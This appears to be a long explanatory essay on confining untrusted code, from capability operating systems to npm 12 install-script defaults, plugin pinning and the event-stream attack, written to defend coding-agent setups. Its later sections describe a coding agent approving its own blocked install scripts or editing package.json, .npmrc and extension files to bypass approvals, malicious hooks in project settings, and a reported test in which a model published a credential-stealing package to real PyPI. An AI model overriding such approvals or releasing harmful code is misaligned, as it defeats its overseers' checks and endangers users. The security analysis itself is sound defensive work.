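Even with a perfect loader, installing the PDF package gives its author influence over the shop. Previously, only the owner and the agent decided what went into the output folder. Now the package's code also determines its contents, and a malicious version could print the attacker's bank account number on every invoice. No smaller endowment would prevent this, because the package needs its write access to do its job, so somebody has to check the invoices.

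Its authority also extends beyond the folder, because customers open the files. An invoice that exploits a flaw in a PDF reader could run code on their computers. A new release of the package could introduce either attack without changing any arrows in the graph.

New behavior can also make existing access more dangerous. The set reach(C) describes what the agent could do in principle, but under Miller's rules an object is also limited by what it can feasibly know or compute, and a package can supply the missing knowledge. Suppose the agent can connect to a test database on the local network but has no login for it. If it installs a package that contains a working attack on that database, and gives the package the same connection, the package can expose the records without any new connection. An attack on the operating system or the language would be worse, because the whole argument relies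 on them to enforce the rules.

### Can the package leak what it reads?

The PDF package has to read customers' names and addresses to write invoices. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asks how to stop a borrowed program from passing such data to the program's owner. He notes that a leak usually leaves no sign, unlike a wrong calculation, which leaves evidence in the program's output.

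Some leaks on Lampson's list are simple. The program could keep the data in memory until its owner next runs it, write the data to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. A capability system can block these routes by giving the program no lasting memory, no shared files and no connection to its owner.

File locks are harder to deal with. On some systems, a program cannot open a file for writing while another has it open for reading. A program that may only read a file can therefore signal a 1 by keeping it open and a 0 by closing it. The receiver reads the bit by trying to open the file for writing. If they use two more files to signal that a bit is ready and that the receiver has read it, the programs can send any message. A program can also send information by varying how much it uses the processor or the disk, which another program detects by measuring the slowdown.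 Lampson calls this last kind a covert channel, one that nobody intended for communication at all.

Under Lampson's strict rules for confinement, a program must keep no memory between runs, and any program it calls must be either trusted or confined as well. The caller must determine what goes out through legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, and through covert ones. The system might have to slow the program down or add pointless disk activity to hide its real behavior. Lampson accepts that this could be burdensome and offers an easier alternative, limiting how much information can leak.

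Many researchers believed that capability systems could not confine programs, because a program that holds a capability can pass it on. Their main evidence was an attack that Earl Boebert described in 1984. In the attack, a program that handles secrets can read a shared file but not write to it, while a program that doesn't handle secrets can do both. The second program stores its write capability in the file. The first program reads that capability and can then use it to write secrets where the second can read them.

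Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if programs can copy capabilities wherever they can copy data. Most capability systems keep the two separate, so the first program can read the file's data but cannot take a capability from it. The rule for introduction also means that a program can pass a capability only to something it is already connected to. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro trace the supposed impossibility results to analyses that looked only at the arrangement of the access graph and left out what a forwarder or filter does with the messages it receives. Shapiro and Weber had already proved formally in 2000 that the capability system EROS can confine programs, though not against covert channels.

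Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, likened the paper by Miller and colleagues to a hypothetical "Monorail Myths Demolished" on a cryptography mailing list in 2015, arguing that well-chosen examples and theoretical solutions can demolish almost any myth. A formal proof refutes the claim that confinement is impossible, but it doesn't resolve Gutmann's doubt about whether people can make such systems work in everyday use.

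The supposed myths are also true of one common kind of capability. If a capability is a string of characters, such as a secret web link or an access token, anyone who has it and can send text can pass it on. Miller accepts that cryptography cannot prevent this between separate machines, because a connection that carries data can also carry a secret. Many of the credentials coding agents use for online services are of this kind. An attacker who copied passwords and keys from Cursor's agent logs was able to use them.

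The invoice is the easiest channel to overlook in the web shop. The package's author could order something and receive a PDF with earlier customers' addresses hidden in it. Lampson's rule about memory suggests starting a fresh copy of the package for each invoice, giving it only that order's data, and letting it write a single file that no later copy can read. That way, no copy has other customers' addresses to hide.

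Covert channels would remain, though the attacker would need a second program that can observe the same machine. A slow channel might not matter much for a long customer list, but even at one bit per second, it would leak a 256-bit cryptographic key in less than five minutes. It is therefore safer never to give the package access to the key.

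## What did earlier capability systems show?

Engineers have been building capability systems since the 1970s, as operating systems, processors, desktop software and programming languages. Some served paying customers for years, although Gutmann doubted that people could make capability systems work in everyday use. Most of these systems could confine untrusted code. Getting existing software to run inside them was harder, because nearly all of it expects ambient authority.

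### KeyKOS and EROS

Tymshare, whose compiler overwrote the billing records, began work on a capability operating system in 1975 because it rented computers to customers who did not trust each other. The system, KeyKOS, ran commercial applications from January 1983, according to Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*.

KeyKOS programmers call a capability a key. *Security in KeyKOS*, by Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, describes two kinds of storage: pages, which hold only data, and nodes, which hold only keys, up to 16 each. To use a key, a program gives the kernel, the core of the operating system, the number of the slot holding it. The program never handles the key itself, so it can't forge one or hide one in a data file, which rules out attacks like Boebert's.

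A program with read-only access to a node could not change the node, but it might fetch a key from it with full rights to something further down and make changes there. KeyKOS therefore has a "sense key", which weakens every key that a program fetches through it. A program with a sense key to a folder of invoice templates would have read-only access to all the subfolders too.

KeyKOS confines untrusted programs with a mechanism called a factory. A developer puts a program's code into a factory, along with any keys the program needs, and seals it. Customers can then order fresh copies of the program, which run in storage the customers provide. Before ordering one, a customer can use a factory of their own to check whether the developer's factory contains keys that lead outside. A key to the developer's storage would fail this check, because the program could use it to copy the customer's data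 there. The check covers only keys, so nobody has to read the program's code.

EROS, a later redesign of KeyKOS, has the same mechanism under the name "constructor". *The EROS Constructor* (Shapiro, 2005) explains that users can find out, before starting a program, whether it would have any capability to the outside world beyond those they provide. The constructor can return the answer immediately. To make sure the constructor is genuine, the user checks it with another system component, and every user account comes with a capability to that component. An attacker could defeat this check by planting fakes of both the constructor and the component that verifies it, but Shapiro considers this hard unless the user's own software is careless.

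npm has no such check. If one of the 31 packages in the invoice example came with a built-in connection to its author's server, a constructor would report the connection before the package ran, however well the author had hidden the code that used it.

Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999) found that basic operations in EROS, a capability system, generally took about as long as similar ones in Linux, though many engineers had expected capability systems to be slow. Slides by Shapiro and colleagues rank performance last among five design priorities. Sending a message took 640 processor cycles in EROS and 454 in L4, a small kernel of the same period. EROS saved more of a program's state at each switch, which closed a covert channel.

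These tests timed single operations. Bomberger and colleagues describe a broader test of a version of Unix that one developer built on top of KeyKOS in six months. It could run copies of existing programs, including compilers and a window system. It created and ended processes six times as fast as Mach 2.5, another Unix system, did on the same type of computer. However, it took almost four times as long to open and close a file, and it moved data between programs at just over half the speed. Files were slow to open because the developer had made each file's record a separate confined object, so finding one file meant switching between several objects. Dividing the system too finely slowed it in places, but using capabilities did not make it slow in general.

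KeyKOS was never widely adopted. Its developers moved to a new company, Key Logic, in 1985. According to the discussion thread *Questions about KeyKOS*, they later adapted it to a personal computer that saw little use. The thread lists EROS and seL4 among KeyKOS's descendants.

### seL4 and what its proofs cover

seL4 is a small kernel that also controls access through capabilities. Its main contribution is a set of mathematical proofs, checked by computer, that the kernel enforces its rules. The seL4 project lists three security properties: no program can write without authority, none can read without authority, and properly configured components stay isolated from each other. The proofs also rule out whole classes of programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

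A proof about source code does not normally show that the compiler translated the code correctly. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that, for some processors, an automatic tool also checks the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The remaining assumptions concern the hardware, the code that starts the computer, and a small amount of assembly code. The project also assumes that devices such as network cards do not bypass the kernel to write to memory.

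NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute that developed the seL4 kernel, presented an information-flow proof covering 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. The proof required turning off direct memory access by devices and did not cover covert timing channels. Some processors cannot clear all the internal state that carries these signals, so a kernel alone cannot close every such channel. The properties proved also vary by processor and configuration.

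For the web shop, such a proof would guarantee that the PDF package can write only where it has a capability to write. It would not help if someone gave the package a capability for the wrong folder. The kernel also can't run Node.js by itself, so the owner could run Linux as a guest on seL4. The proofs would then help to separate that guest from others, but all 31 packages inside it would have the same ambient authority as before.

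### Capsicum and the cost of converting programs

In *Capsicum*, Watson, Anderson and colleagues add capabilities to Unix instead of replacing it. A Unix program that opens a file receives a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. Programs can pass descriptors to each other but can't forge them, so Capsicum builds its capabilities from descriptors. Each capability combines a descriptor with a list of permitted operations, chosen from about 60. A program can attenuate a capability by removing operations from the list, but it can't add any.

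A program in a pure capability system gets its first capabilities from whoever starts it, in a chain that goes back to one capability for the whole machine. Capsicum avoids the need for this chain, as the Capsicum Linux blog (2015) explains. A program starts with ordinary ambient authority, opens what it needs, and then calls `cap_enter` to enter capability mode. The program cannot leave this mode, and any process it starts is also in capability mode.

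In capability mode, a program cannot open a file by its full path or look up other processes, but it can still use the descriptors it holds. A descriptor for a folder lets it open files inside that folder. The system rejects any path containing `..`, the Unix name for the folder above, because with a looser check, two sandboxed programs working together could move folders around during a lookup and escape.

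Watson and colleagues converted four programs:

| Program | Lines changed or added | What the conversion involved |
|---|---|---|
| tcpdump, which displays network traffic | 2 to enter capability mode, and a few more to restrict access to the terminal | The program already opened its resources first, but looking up internet names stopped working |
| dhclient, which obtains a network address | 2 | The program was already split into a privileged and an unprivileged part |
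| gzip, which compresses files | 409, about 16% of the program | The compression code had to move into a separate process |
| Chromium, the web browser | About 100, in a program of 4.3 million | The browser already displayed pages in separate processes |

Programs that already had a suitable structure needed few lines changed. Even tcpdump, though, had a hidden dependency. A system library opened its settings file only at the first name lookup, when tcpdump was already in capability mode and could no longer open the file. The programmers fixed this by sending lookups to another program.

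The gzip conversion had a less obvious bug. The programmers had forgotten to pass the chosen compression level to the new process, so it used the wrong method. The compiler gave no warning, but they became suspicious because the new version seemed faster than the old one. After they fixed this, the sandbox added about 2.4 milliseconds each time gzip started, whatever the size of the file.

Chromium also shows how much sandboxing depends on the operating system. In 2010, its sandbox took 22,350 lines of code on Windows and 11,301 in one of its Linux versions. The Windows version could still let a compromised page contact any server on the internet. Browsers have changed a great deal since then.

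Capability mode applies to a whole process. In this mode, the web shop could not open new connections to its database by address, so a programmer would have to move the PDF code into its own process. That process would start with access to the templates, the fonts and the output folder. The 30 helper packages would share this access, since they run in the same process as the PDF package. Any helper that tried to open a font by its full path would fail, as tcpdump's name lookup did.

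Capsicum became part of FreeBSD, a free Unix system, as an experimental feature in version 9.0, according to the Cambridge Computer Laboratory. Programmers still have to convert software one program at a time. If they can predict which resources a program will need, Freeland (2025) advises in *Sandbox Your Program Using FreeBSD's Capsicum*, they should open those first, and otherwise confine only the dangerous parts. A program that must request new resources later can use helper services outside the sandbox, but these can restore authority it doesn't need. For example, a program that opens the network service to look up one address also gets the service's other functions unless the programmer turns them off.

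### New foundations: Fuchsia and CHERI

Google took the harder route with Fuchsia, an operating system with a new kernel. Fuchsia programs refer to resources through handles, each with its own rights. A program can access only the files and services that other parts of the system have passed to it, so it has no shared file system to search. Google released Fuchsia on its Nest Hub smart display in 2021. A company that controls both a device and its software can make this kind of change more easily than one whose customers expect their old programs to run.

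CHERI adds support for capabilities to the processor. C and C++ programs find data in memory through pointers, which are numbers on ordinary processors. CHERI replaces each pointer with a capability that includes the limits of the memory it may reach and the operations it allows. A hidden tag marks the capability as genuine, and the processor clears the tag if a program tries to alter the capability as ordinary data. Each capability is twice the size of a normal 64-bit pointer, so programs that store many pointers need more memory.

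This would help with the one package in the invoice example that contains native code, because its C++ code could no longer turn a number into a reference to memory. A programmer would still have to limit which files the code could open through the operating system. In *CheriOS*, Esswood designed an operating system around such hardware, aiming to give strong guarantees even to C programmers. Arm, whose processor designs most phones use, has built a prototype CHERI processor called Morello.

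### The powerbox

Capsicum works best when a program's needs are predictable, but a spreadsheet program has to open whichever file its user wants next. CapDesk, an experimental desktop, and Polaris, which Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory built for Windows XP, handled this with a powerbox, a trusted file dialog in which choosing a file also gives the program access to it.

Polaris runs the spreadsheet program in a restricted Windows account that cannot read the user's documents. Opening a file takes these steps:

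1. The user clicks "Open" in the spreadsheet program.
2. Polaris replaces the program's file dialog with one from the powerbox, which has access to all the user's files.
3. The user picks a file.
4. Polaris copies the file to a folder the restricted account can use, and a separate program keeps the copy and the original the same.

The spreadsheet program can now edit that file but none of the user's other files. It has standing access only to things it needs every time it runs, such as its own fonts and libraries. If the program that updates the original file crashes or otherwise stops, the spreadsheet program can no longer change the original.

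The powerbox makes a separate permission prompt unnecessary because the user has already decided to open the file by choosing it. Where a program can request any file by name, a user who sees a prompt has no good way to tell whether their own click or a virus caused it. Under Polaris, a virus in a spreadsheet program could display the file dialog but could not pick a file. It might trick a user with several windows open into choosing a file for the wrong program, so Polaris shows the name of each confined program in its title bar.

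About 25 people at Hewlett-Packard used an early version of Polaris from 2005. One executive worked with it for several days before anyone told him it was there. Viruses ran in some confined programs, but the damage users reported stayed inside the restricted accounts. The trial was small, was run by the system's developers, and had no comparison group. Polaris could not run many games, and it had trouble with spreadsheets that referred to other spreadsheets. It also did not limit network access, so a virus could still have sent out the document the user was editing. In 2006, Hewlett-Packard had no plans to make it a product.

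A powerbox needs a user action that identifies the resource, and an instruction to an agent sometimes does this. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking an agent to comment on a particular numbered issue on a project site. The request implies write access to that issue's comment box and nothing else. But the request "Add PDF invoices" doesn't identify the templates or the output folder. The agent has to work out which folders the package needs, so the owner's request cannot grant access the way picking a file does.

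### E, Joe-E and Caja

Programming languages can apply capabilities to units smaller than a process. Miller and others designed E, the language CapDesk's developers used. It follows the object-capability model, so two objects in one program can have different access. But people who wanted these guarantees had to write their software in a new language, without the libraries they already used.

Joe-E is a subset of Java that excludes features that break capability rules, such as mutable global variables. A checker rejects code that uses these features. Programmers could keep their Java tools, but much existing Java code would not pass the checker.

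Google's Caja did something similar for JavaScript, letting a website include third-party code without giving it control of the whole page. Caja translated the code into a safer form and gave it restricted versions of the browser's functions. Google retired Caja in 2021. By then, Google was no longer keeping the project up to date with web security research, and researchers had reported vulnerabilities.

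A layer like Caja needs constant maintenance because each new browser feature can give code another way to reach the page or the network, and someone has to find and block it. Hardened JavaScript continues Caja's approach and builds more of the protection into the language.

### Did capability systems fail?

Most earlier capability systems failed commercially. In June 1999, LWN, a news site for Linux users, published a prediction that Unix's successor would probably resemble EROS, a capability-based operating system. More than a decade later, Watson and colleagues noted that capabilities in operating systems had not been widely deployed. Linux, which keeps Unix's approach to files, now runs most web servers.

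The Linux developer Theodore Ts'o pointed out one reason in the same month as the prediction. Ts'o (1999) wrote on the Linux kernel mailing list that capabilities would end any hope of compatibility with POSIX, the standard that lets programs run on different Unix systems. The calls that open files, delete files or accept network connections would each need an extra argument for the capability. He also saw a benefit in the extra argument, since programs could no longer use special privileges by accident.

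Capsicum and the Unix version for KeyKOS both show that compatibility is possible, but old programs that run unchanged in a shared environment keep their ambient authority within it. To set tighter limits, programmers must divide the programs into parts, which Watson and colleagues call "the single largest problem" with Capsicum and similar approaches. They have to find a useful place to divide the code, pass data between the parts, and make sure that the division improves security.

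Defenders of capabilities can reply that browsers and phones adopted much of the idea. Chromium displays web pages in confined processes and passes them fonts as open file descriptors. A web page cannot search the user's disk for a photo to upload. Instead, the browser shows a file dialog and gives the page only the file the user chooses. Phones confine each app and often use similar dialogs for photos.

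Phone apps are a partial precedent for running third-party code under least authority. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how an Android developer picks from a fixed set of permissions and presents them to the user. One permission often covers a whole category, such as all the user's contacts, where a capability could cover a single contact. Android also relies on the developer knowing in advance what the app will do. Phones could impose confinement partly because their developers were writing new apps for them. A web shop's packages come from the older tradition of Unix and Node.js, where code is written on the assumption that it can open any file it can name.

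### What changes if an agent can rewrite the code?

A major drawback of these systems was the time programmers spent adapting code to them. An agent could make many of the tedious changes, such as adding an argument for the output folder to every function between the shop and the code that writes the file. FreeBSD already has a tracing tool that lists each operation capability mode would block. An agent could run the PDF code under this tool, change the code behind each listed operation, and repeat.

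There is some evidence that agents can write in this style. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents write code in a form of Scala whose compiler checks how programs use capabilities. The agents did their tasks about as well as without the restrictions. However, they were writing new code, which is easier than converting a package whose helpers open fonts by name several function calls deep.

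Agents would probably make the same kind of mistake as the gzip programmers, whose converted program ran but did something slightly different. Tracing also finds only operations that occur during a test. If the package loads a special font only for Japanese invoices, the problem might not appear until the first Japanese customer places an order.

The agent would have to repeat the conversion for each new release of any of the 31 packages, unless the package's maintainers accepted the changes. A shop that put off this work could miss security fixes. The converted packages would also not match the registry's hashes for the originals, so the owner would need another way to check where the code came from.

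Missed file operations are a smaller danger. If the agent overlooks a line that opens a file by name, the operating system or the language blocks that line when it runs. The greater danger is that an agent told to make the tests pass gives the package access to the whole project folder. The tests would pass with narrower access too, so someone has to check the list of capabilities that the package receives. For the invoice job, that list should have three entries, far less to review than the code of 31 packages.

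## When does fetched code first run, and can fetching be separated from running?

Limiting the PDF package to a short list of capabilities takes effect only when the shop loads the package. By then, code from the 31 packages may already have run during installation, with access to everything the developer's account can reach. Downloading a file does not run it. Something on the machine has to start the code, and a check can be placed at each possible trigger.

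| Moment | What starts the code | Does npm 12 block it by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading | Settings inside a dependency that comes from a Git repository | Yes |
| Installing | An install script, or npm's own compile command for native code | Yes |
| Opening the project folder | A settings file for an editor or coding agent | No |
| Testing | The test program, which loads the project's modules | No |
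| Importing | Node.js, which executes a module from top to bottom | No |

The download row is the least obvious. A project can depend on a Git repository instead of a package in the registry. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that such a dependency could include npm settings that replaced the Git program with another one. npm then ran the replacement, even if the user had turned off install scripts.

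Python's installer, pip, has a similar problem. It receives a package either as a wheel, which it only unpacks, or as source code, which it builds by running a program from the package. pip sometimes has to run that program to learn what the package depends on, so even `pip download` can execute third-party code. Wheels are safer, but a wheel can install a `.pth` file, and Python executes certain lines in such files every time it starts, before any program imports the package.

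### Opening a folder

Editors and coding agents read settings from the project they open, and some of these settings contain commands that run automatically, which Claude Code calls hooks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three vulnerabilities, reported to Anthropic between mid-2025 and January 2026, that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a developer copied a repository to review a proposed change, and its settings file contained an attacker's hook. Claude Code read the file while starting up and ran the hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

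Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it parses or executes the project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet.

The user's answer applies to the folder as it was at that moment, but Shai-Hulud worms can change its settings later. The hooks they add start the malware with each new session, according to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026). If the shop's owner trusted the project months ago, a hook that malware added yesterday will run unless the tool asks again after a change. npm unpacks packages into `node_modules`, so some of a package's code normally has to run before it can add such a hook.

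### What npm 12 changed

npm 12, which GitHub released in July 2026, blocks the earliest triggers unless the project opts back in. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) lists three new defaults:

- npm no longer runs a dependency's `preinstall`, `install` or `postinstall` script. This includes the default compile command and the `prepare` scripts of dependencies from Git repositories and local folders.
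- npm refuses dependencies from Git repositories, including transitive ones.
- npm refuses dependencies from other web addresses, such as an archive on a company's own site. Archives on the registry's host still install as before.

In the invoice example, npm would unpack all 31 packages, skip the compile step for the native one, and then list the packages whose scripts it skipped. The owner can then run `npm approve-scripts` with the native package's name. According to npm, this command writes an entry to the `allowScripts` field in `package.json`, the file that lists the project's dependencies. The decision then applies to colleagues and build servers that use the same file. The owner can also record a refusal, which `npm approve-scripts` will not overturn.

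npm's *feat* (2026), the code change that introduced the field, identifies a package by its download address in the lockfile, because a malicious package could pose as an approved one by putting a false name inside the package.

*Make install scripts opt-in* (JamieMagee, 2026), the proposal behind the new default, cites a March 2026 attack on the package Axios. The attacker took over a lead maintainer's account and added a dependency whose only purpose was to run its `postinstall` script. Axios never imported the dependency, so with install scripts off, the malware would have been downloaded but never run. Malware in a module that a program does import, as in indexed-btree, would still run, but only when someone starts the program.

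In the discussion of the proposal, one developer asked why npm should keep install scripts at all. Another replied that a few packages still need them, such as the drawing library canvas, which contains native code. Many others now publish precompiled versions as ordinary packages, which npm only has to unpack.

By default, an approval names an exact version, so a new release needs a new approval. ApostropheCMS, a maker of website software, calls this a trap for long-lived projects, because npm silently skips the script after each update until someone approves the new version. It advises approving the name alone for packages that a project will keep updating. This is more convenient, but it also approves any version an attacker publishes after stealing the maintainer's account.

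Even an exact version does not always determine what runs. A package's script can download a program from a fixed address and start it, and whoever controls the address can replace the program at any time without changing the package or its hash. A developer raised this case against the proposal. Cutting off the network while the script runs solves the problem, which a list of approved packages cannot do.

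### Other package managers

npm changed its default later than its competitors. JamieMagee counts pnpm, Bun, Deno and the current line of Yarn as already blocking dependencies' scripts, and Stéphane Robert's blog dates pnpm's change to January 2025. The Python tools are harder to compare because they run build programs instead of install scripts.

| Tool | What it runs by default while installing | How to change this |
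|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | No dependency scripts | Approve packages in `package.json` |
| pnpm | No dependency scripts | Approve packages in the project's pnpm settings |
| Bun | Only scripts of packages on a built-in list of popular ones | List trusted packages in `package.json` |
| Yarn, current line | No dependency scripts | Allow packages one by one in `package.json` |
| pip | The build program of any package that arrives as source code | Accept only wheels, with `--only-binary :all:` |
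| uv | The same as pip | Refuse to build, with `--no-build` |

pnpm has begun to treat approval as a choice among several permissions. A package can now also bring agent skills, which are instructions and scripts for a coding agent to load, and pnpm links these into the agent's folders only after approval. Until a release in November 2026, the command `pnpm approve` gave a package both permissions even if it had no request pending. In that case pnpm now asks which ones to grant.

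### Can an agent approve its own request?

An agent can run `npm approve-scripts` itself, because it runs under the owner's account and npm cannot distinguish between them. It doesn't need to be malicious to do this. If the invoice tests fail because the native package was never compiled, and npm's output lists the skipped script, approving that script is the obvious next step. The `--all` option approves every waiting script at once.

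An agent that can only edit files can reach the same result in other ways. It can write the approval into `package.json` directly, or delete a refusal. It can also allow Git dependencies again in `.npmrc`, the project's settings file. npm's *Config* documentation says that command-line options override environment variables, which override the project's settings, which override the user's. A looser rule in the project therefore overrides a stricter one in the owner's home folder. npm also runs the project's `.npm-extension.mjs` file if there is one, so an agent could put its own code there to run at the next installation.

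In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides whether to allow each action. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes the March 2026 version of its rule on installing packages, which allowed the agent to install dependencies that the project already declared, as long as the agent had not changed the list during the session. The rule did not cover package names the agent had chosen itself, such as the PDF package. This distinction is sensible, but the model applying it can misjudge a case. Willison also notes that a declared dependency without a fixed version can still bring in a malicious new release.

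A more secure setup keeps the approvals where the agent cannot write. The agent can propose changes by editing `package.json`, but a separate installer, running under another account or on another machine, uses only the approvals the owner has reviewed. The installer also has to ignore the project's own npm settings and extension file, because the agent could use them to bypass the approvals.

### Checking what arrived

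Blocking scripts delays a malicious package but doesn't make it safe, so which code gets fetched also matters. If an archive changes after the lockfile records its hash, the hashes no longer match and npm won't install it.

The lockfile gives no such protection when the agent first adds the PDF package. npm has no earlier hashes to compare against, so it records the hashes of whatever the registry serves. If one of the 31 packages is already malicious, the lockfile pins the malicious version.

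Two programs can also read the same archive differently, even when its hash matches. An archive with malformed headers could produce different files under pnpm than under npm, so someone who inspected the package with one tool might not see what the other installed. pnpm fixed this in the November release, and now reads such archives exactly as npm does or rejects them.

Coding agents install plugins from marketplaces, which pin each plugin to one reviewed version by recording its Git hash. *Plugin4Shell*, a vulnerability report that the security company AIR published in September 2026, found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request fetch different code, which the agent would install while still reporting the reviewed version.

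Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced a harmless installed plugin without any action by the user. Marketplaces could not fully solve the problem because the agent fetches the code on the user's machine. The remedy is a short check after the download that compares the code's hash with the pin and stops if they differ. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes, Microsoft had not, and Google planned to retire Gemini CLI without one.

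AIR sells its own marketplace, which it says the flaw did not affect. The evidence that the flaw exists doesn't depend on AIR's word, since two of the vendors changed their products.

### Waiting before installing

Many malicious releases disappear within hours, so waiting before installing a new release is an effective defense. An agent that accepted only releases at least a day old would have skipped the malicious Nx versions and installed the previous version.

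pnpm has applied a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026, according to Robert's blog. npm has a similar setting, `min-release-age`, but leaves it off. GitHub (2026) introduced a three-day wait in July for Dependabot, its service that proposes updates to a project's dependencies.

Agents probably gain more from waiting than people do, because they install packages so often. Bloom Security, which sells protection against this risk, estimates from its customers' data that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's. Adebayo adds that these figures leave out transitive dependencies.

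The wait only works if someone examines new releases in the meantime. Trent describes a security test at Anthropic in which the model Claude Mythos 5 published a credential-stealing package to PyPI because it mistook the real PyPI for part of a simulation. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, including a security company's scanner. A one-day wait would have protected the ordinary systems among them. It would not have helped against the malicious dependency in event-stream, which went unnoticed for weeks in 2018.

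Waiting also delays fixes. If the only version that fixes a security flaw is too new, npm keeps the vulnerable version and reports an error. Dependabot avoids this by exempting security updates from the wait, and npm lets a project exempt packages by name.

### What provenance can tell

Provenance, the signed record of a package's source and build, is most useful together with trusted publishing. In trusted publishing, a maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and automated workflow may publish a package. Each time the workflow runs, GitHub confirms the workflow's identity and npm issues a credential that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent publishing password on the maintainer's laptop for malware to steal.

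In October 2026 Bloom disclosed a flaw in npm's trusted publishing. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number, but npm identified repositories only by name. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) explains that when a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, its old name could become free for anyone to register. The new owner of the name could then publish a package that belonged to someone else. The release would carry valid provenance, which accurately named the attacker's repository.

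Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages and tested the attack on one of its own. Bloom researcher Golan Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had used the attack. Under GitHub's fix, a new publishing arrangement expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say whether the fix also covers arrangements that maintainers had used before. The mistake resembles the one behind Tymshare's billing file, because both systems granted authority based on a name.

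Provenance can also be valid when a legitimate repository publishes malicious code. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* found that, in the attack on Red Hat's packages, the attacker used a maintainer's account to add a counterfeit release workflow on short-lived branches, where the main branch's protection didn't apply. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance in September. Valid provenance therefore doesn't show that code is safe, though missing provenance is a reason for suspicion, as it was with Nx.

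### Fetching first, running later

To steal a secret, malicious code has to run, find the secret and send it somewhere. A two-phase design prevents all three from happening together. In the fetch phase, a downloader has network access but no secrets, and executes nothing it downloads. In the run phase, the code executes without network access. The design works even if nobody recognizes the package as malicious.

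Nix, a package manager that builds software from exact descriptions, has separated fetching from running for years. On Linux, it normally runs each build in a sandbox with no network access and only the inputs named in the description. The exception is a fixed-output derivation, a step whose author states the hash of the result in advance. Nix gives this step network access and rejects the result if the hash differs. For a JavaScript project, one such step downloads every package listed in the lockfile, and a later step installs and compiles them offline.

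Authors often get the hash by entering a false one, running the step and copying the correct value from the error message. Like creating a new lockfile, this accepts whatever arrives the first time. The check also has to cover the finished result. In 2024 Nix's developers fixed a flaw that let a download step pass an open file descriptor for its output to another program, which could change the file after Nix had approved it. The open descriptor worked like a capability that had not been revoked.

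In the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, a setup script first prepares the machine, using internet access and any secrets the owner has supplied. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the internet before the agent starts. If planted text later misleads the agent, or a test imports a malicious package, neither the agent nor the package can find the setup secrets or, with the internet disconnected, send data out directly.

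During setup, however, an install script has access to both the secrets and the network. Codex withholds both from the agent but doesn't separate fetching code from running it. An owner can come closer to Nix's arrangement by supplying no secrets and leaving install scripts off during setup. The fixed order is also inconvenient when the agent needs a new package partway through a task, because the owner then has to add it to the setup script or give the agent some network access.

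### The invoice packages in two phases

Suppose the web shop uses a strict version of this design. The agent proposes the PDF package by editing `package.json`, and a separate installer does the rest:

1. It resolves the 31 packages to exact versions that are at least a few days old, and writes the lockfile.
2. It downloads the archives from the registry and checks their hashes. It can read the lockfile but not the owner's keys or the shop's customer data.
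3. It reports that one package needs compiling. The owner approves that version.
4. It disconnects the network and compiles the package, with write access only to that package's build folder.
5. The agent writes the invoice function and runs the tests, still without a network connection.

A `preinstall` script like Miasma's would not run unless the owner approved it. Even if the owner did so by mistake, the script could not download its main payload or upload what it found.

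The fourth step may fail the first time because the usual compile tool for Node.js packages downloads some of Node's source files when it needs them, and some packages fetch a ready-made binary during installation. The installer has to obtain these files in the fetch phase and record their hashes too. Packages published to npm in compiled form avoid the problem because the lockfile already covers them. Private registries also require a password, which a small proxy outside the downloader can hold and add to each request.

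Limiting what a build script can write matters as much as denying it network access, because the limit keeps the script from altering the checkout code. But even a confined build can put harmful instructions into the compiled file it is supposed to produce.

Those instructions run when the shop goes live. The server can't stay offline because it has to accept orders and query the customer database, and the packages it imports still run with its full authority. A payload that did nothing during the tests can now act. No npm setting affects this because npm has already finished, so access can only be withheld inside the running program.

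## Can one package be confined inside the program that imports it?

The event-stream attack of 2018 is a good test of whether a program can confine one of its own packages. The attackers targeted Copay, a Bitcoin wallet that had to hold private keys and use the network, but the package that carried their code needed access to neither.

Event-stream helps JavaScript programs process data piece by piece, and developers downloaded it about two million times a week. Its maintainer handed it over to a volunteer, who added a new dependency called flatmap-stream on 9 September. The volunteer accepted a range of versions of it, not one exact version. A malicious release within that range appeared on 5 October, and npm removed it on 26 November. Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, reconstruct the three stages of the code:

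1. When a program imported flatmap-stream, the code read the description of the project from an environment variable and used it as a key to decrypt the next stage. Only Copay's description worked, so the code did nothing in other projects.
2. The decrypted code checked whether a developer was building a release of Copay. If so, it wrote the last stage into a file that belonged to another package, a barcode library, and reset the file's timestamps. It restored the original file when the build ended.
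3. The last stage reached customers inside the wallet. It replaced the function that fetches private keys with one that also sent them to a server in Malaysia, if the account held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash.

Copay confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the malicious code, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*.

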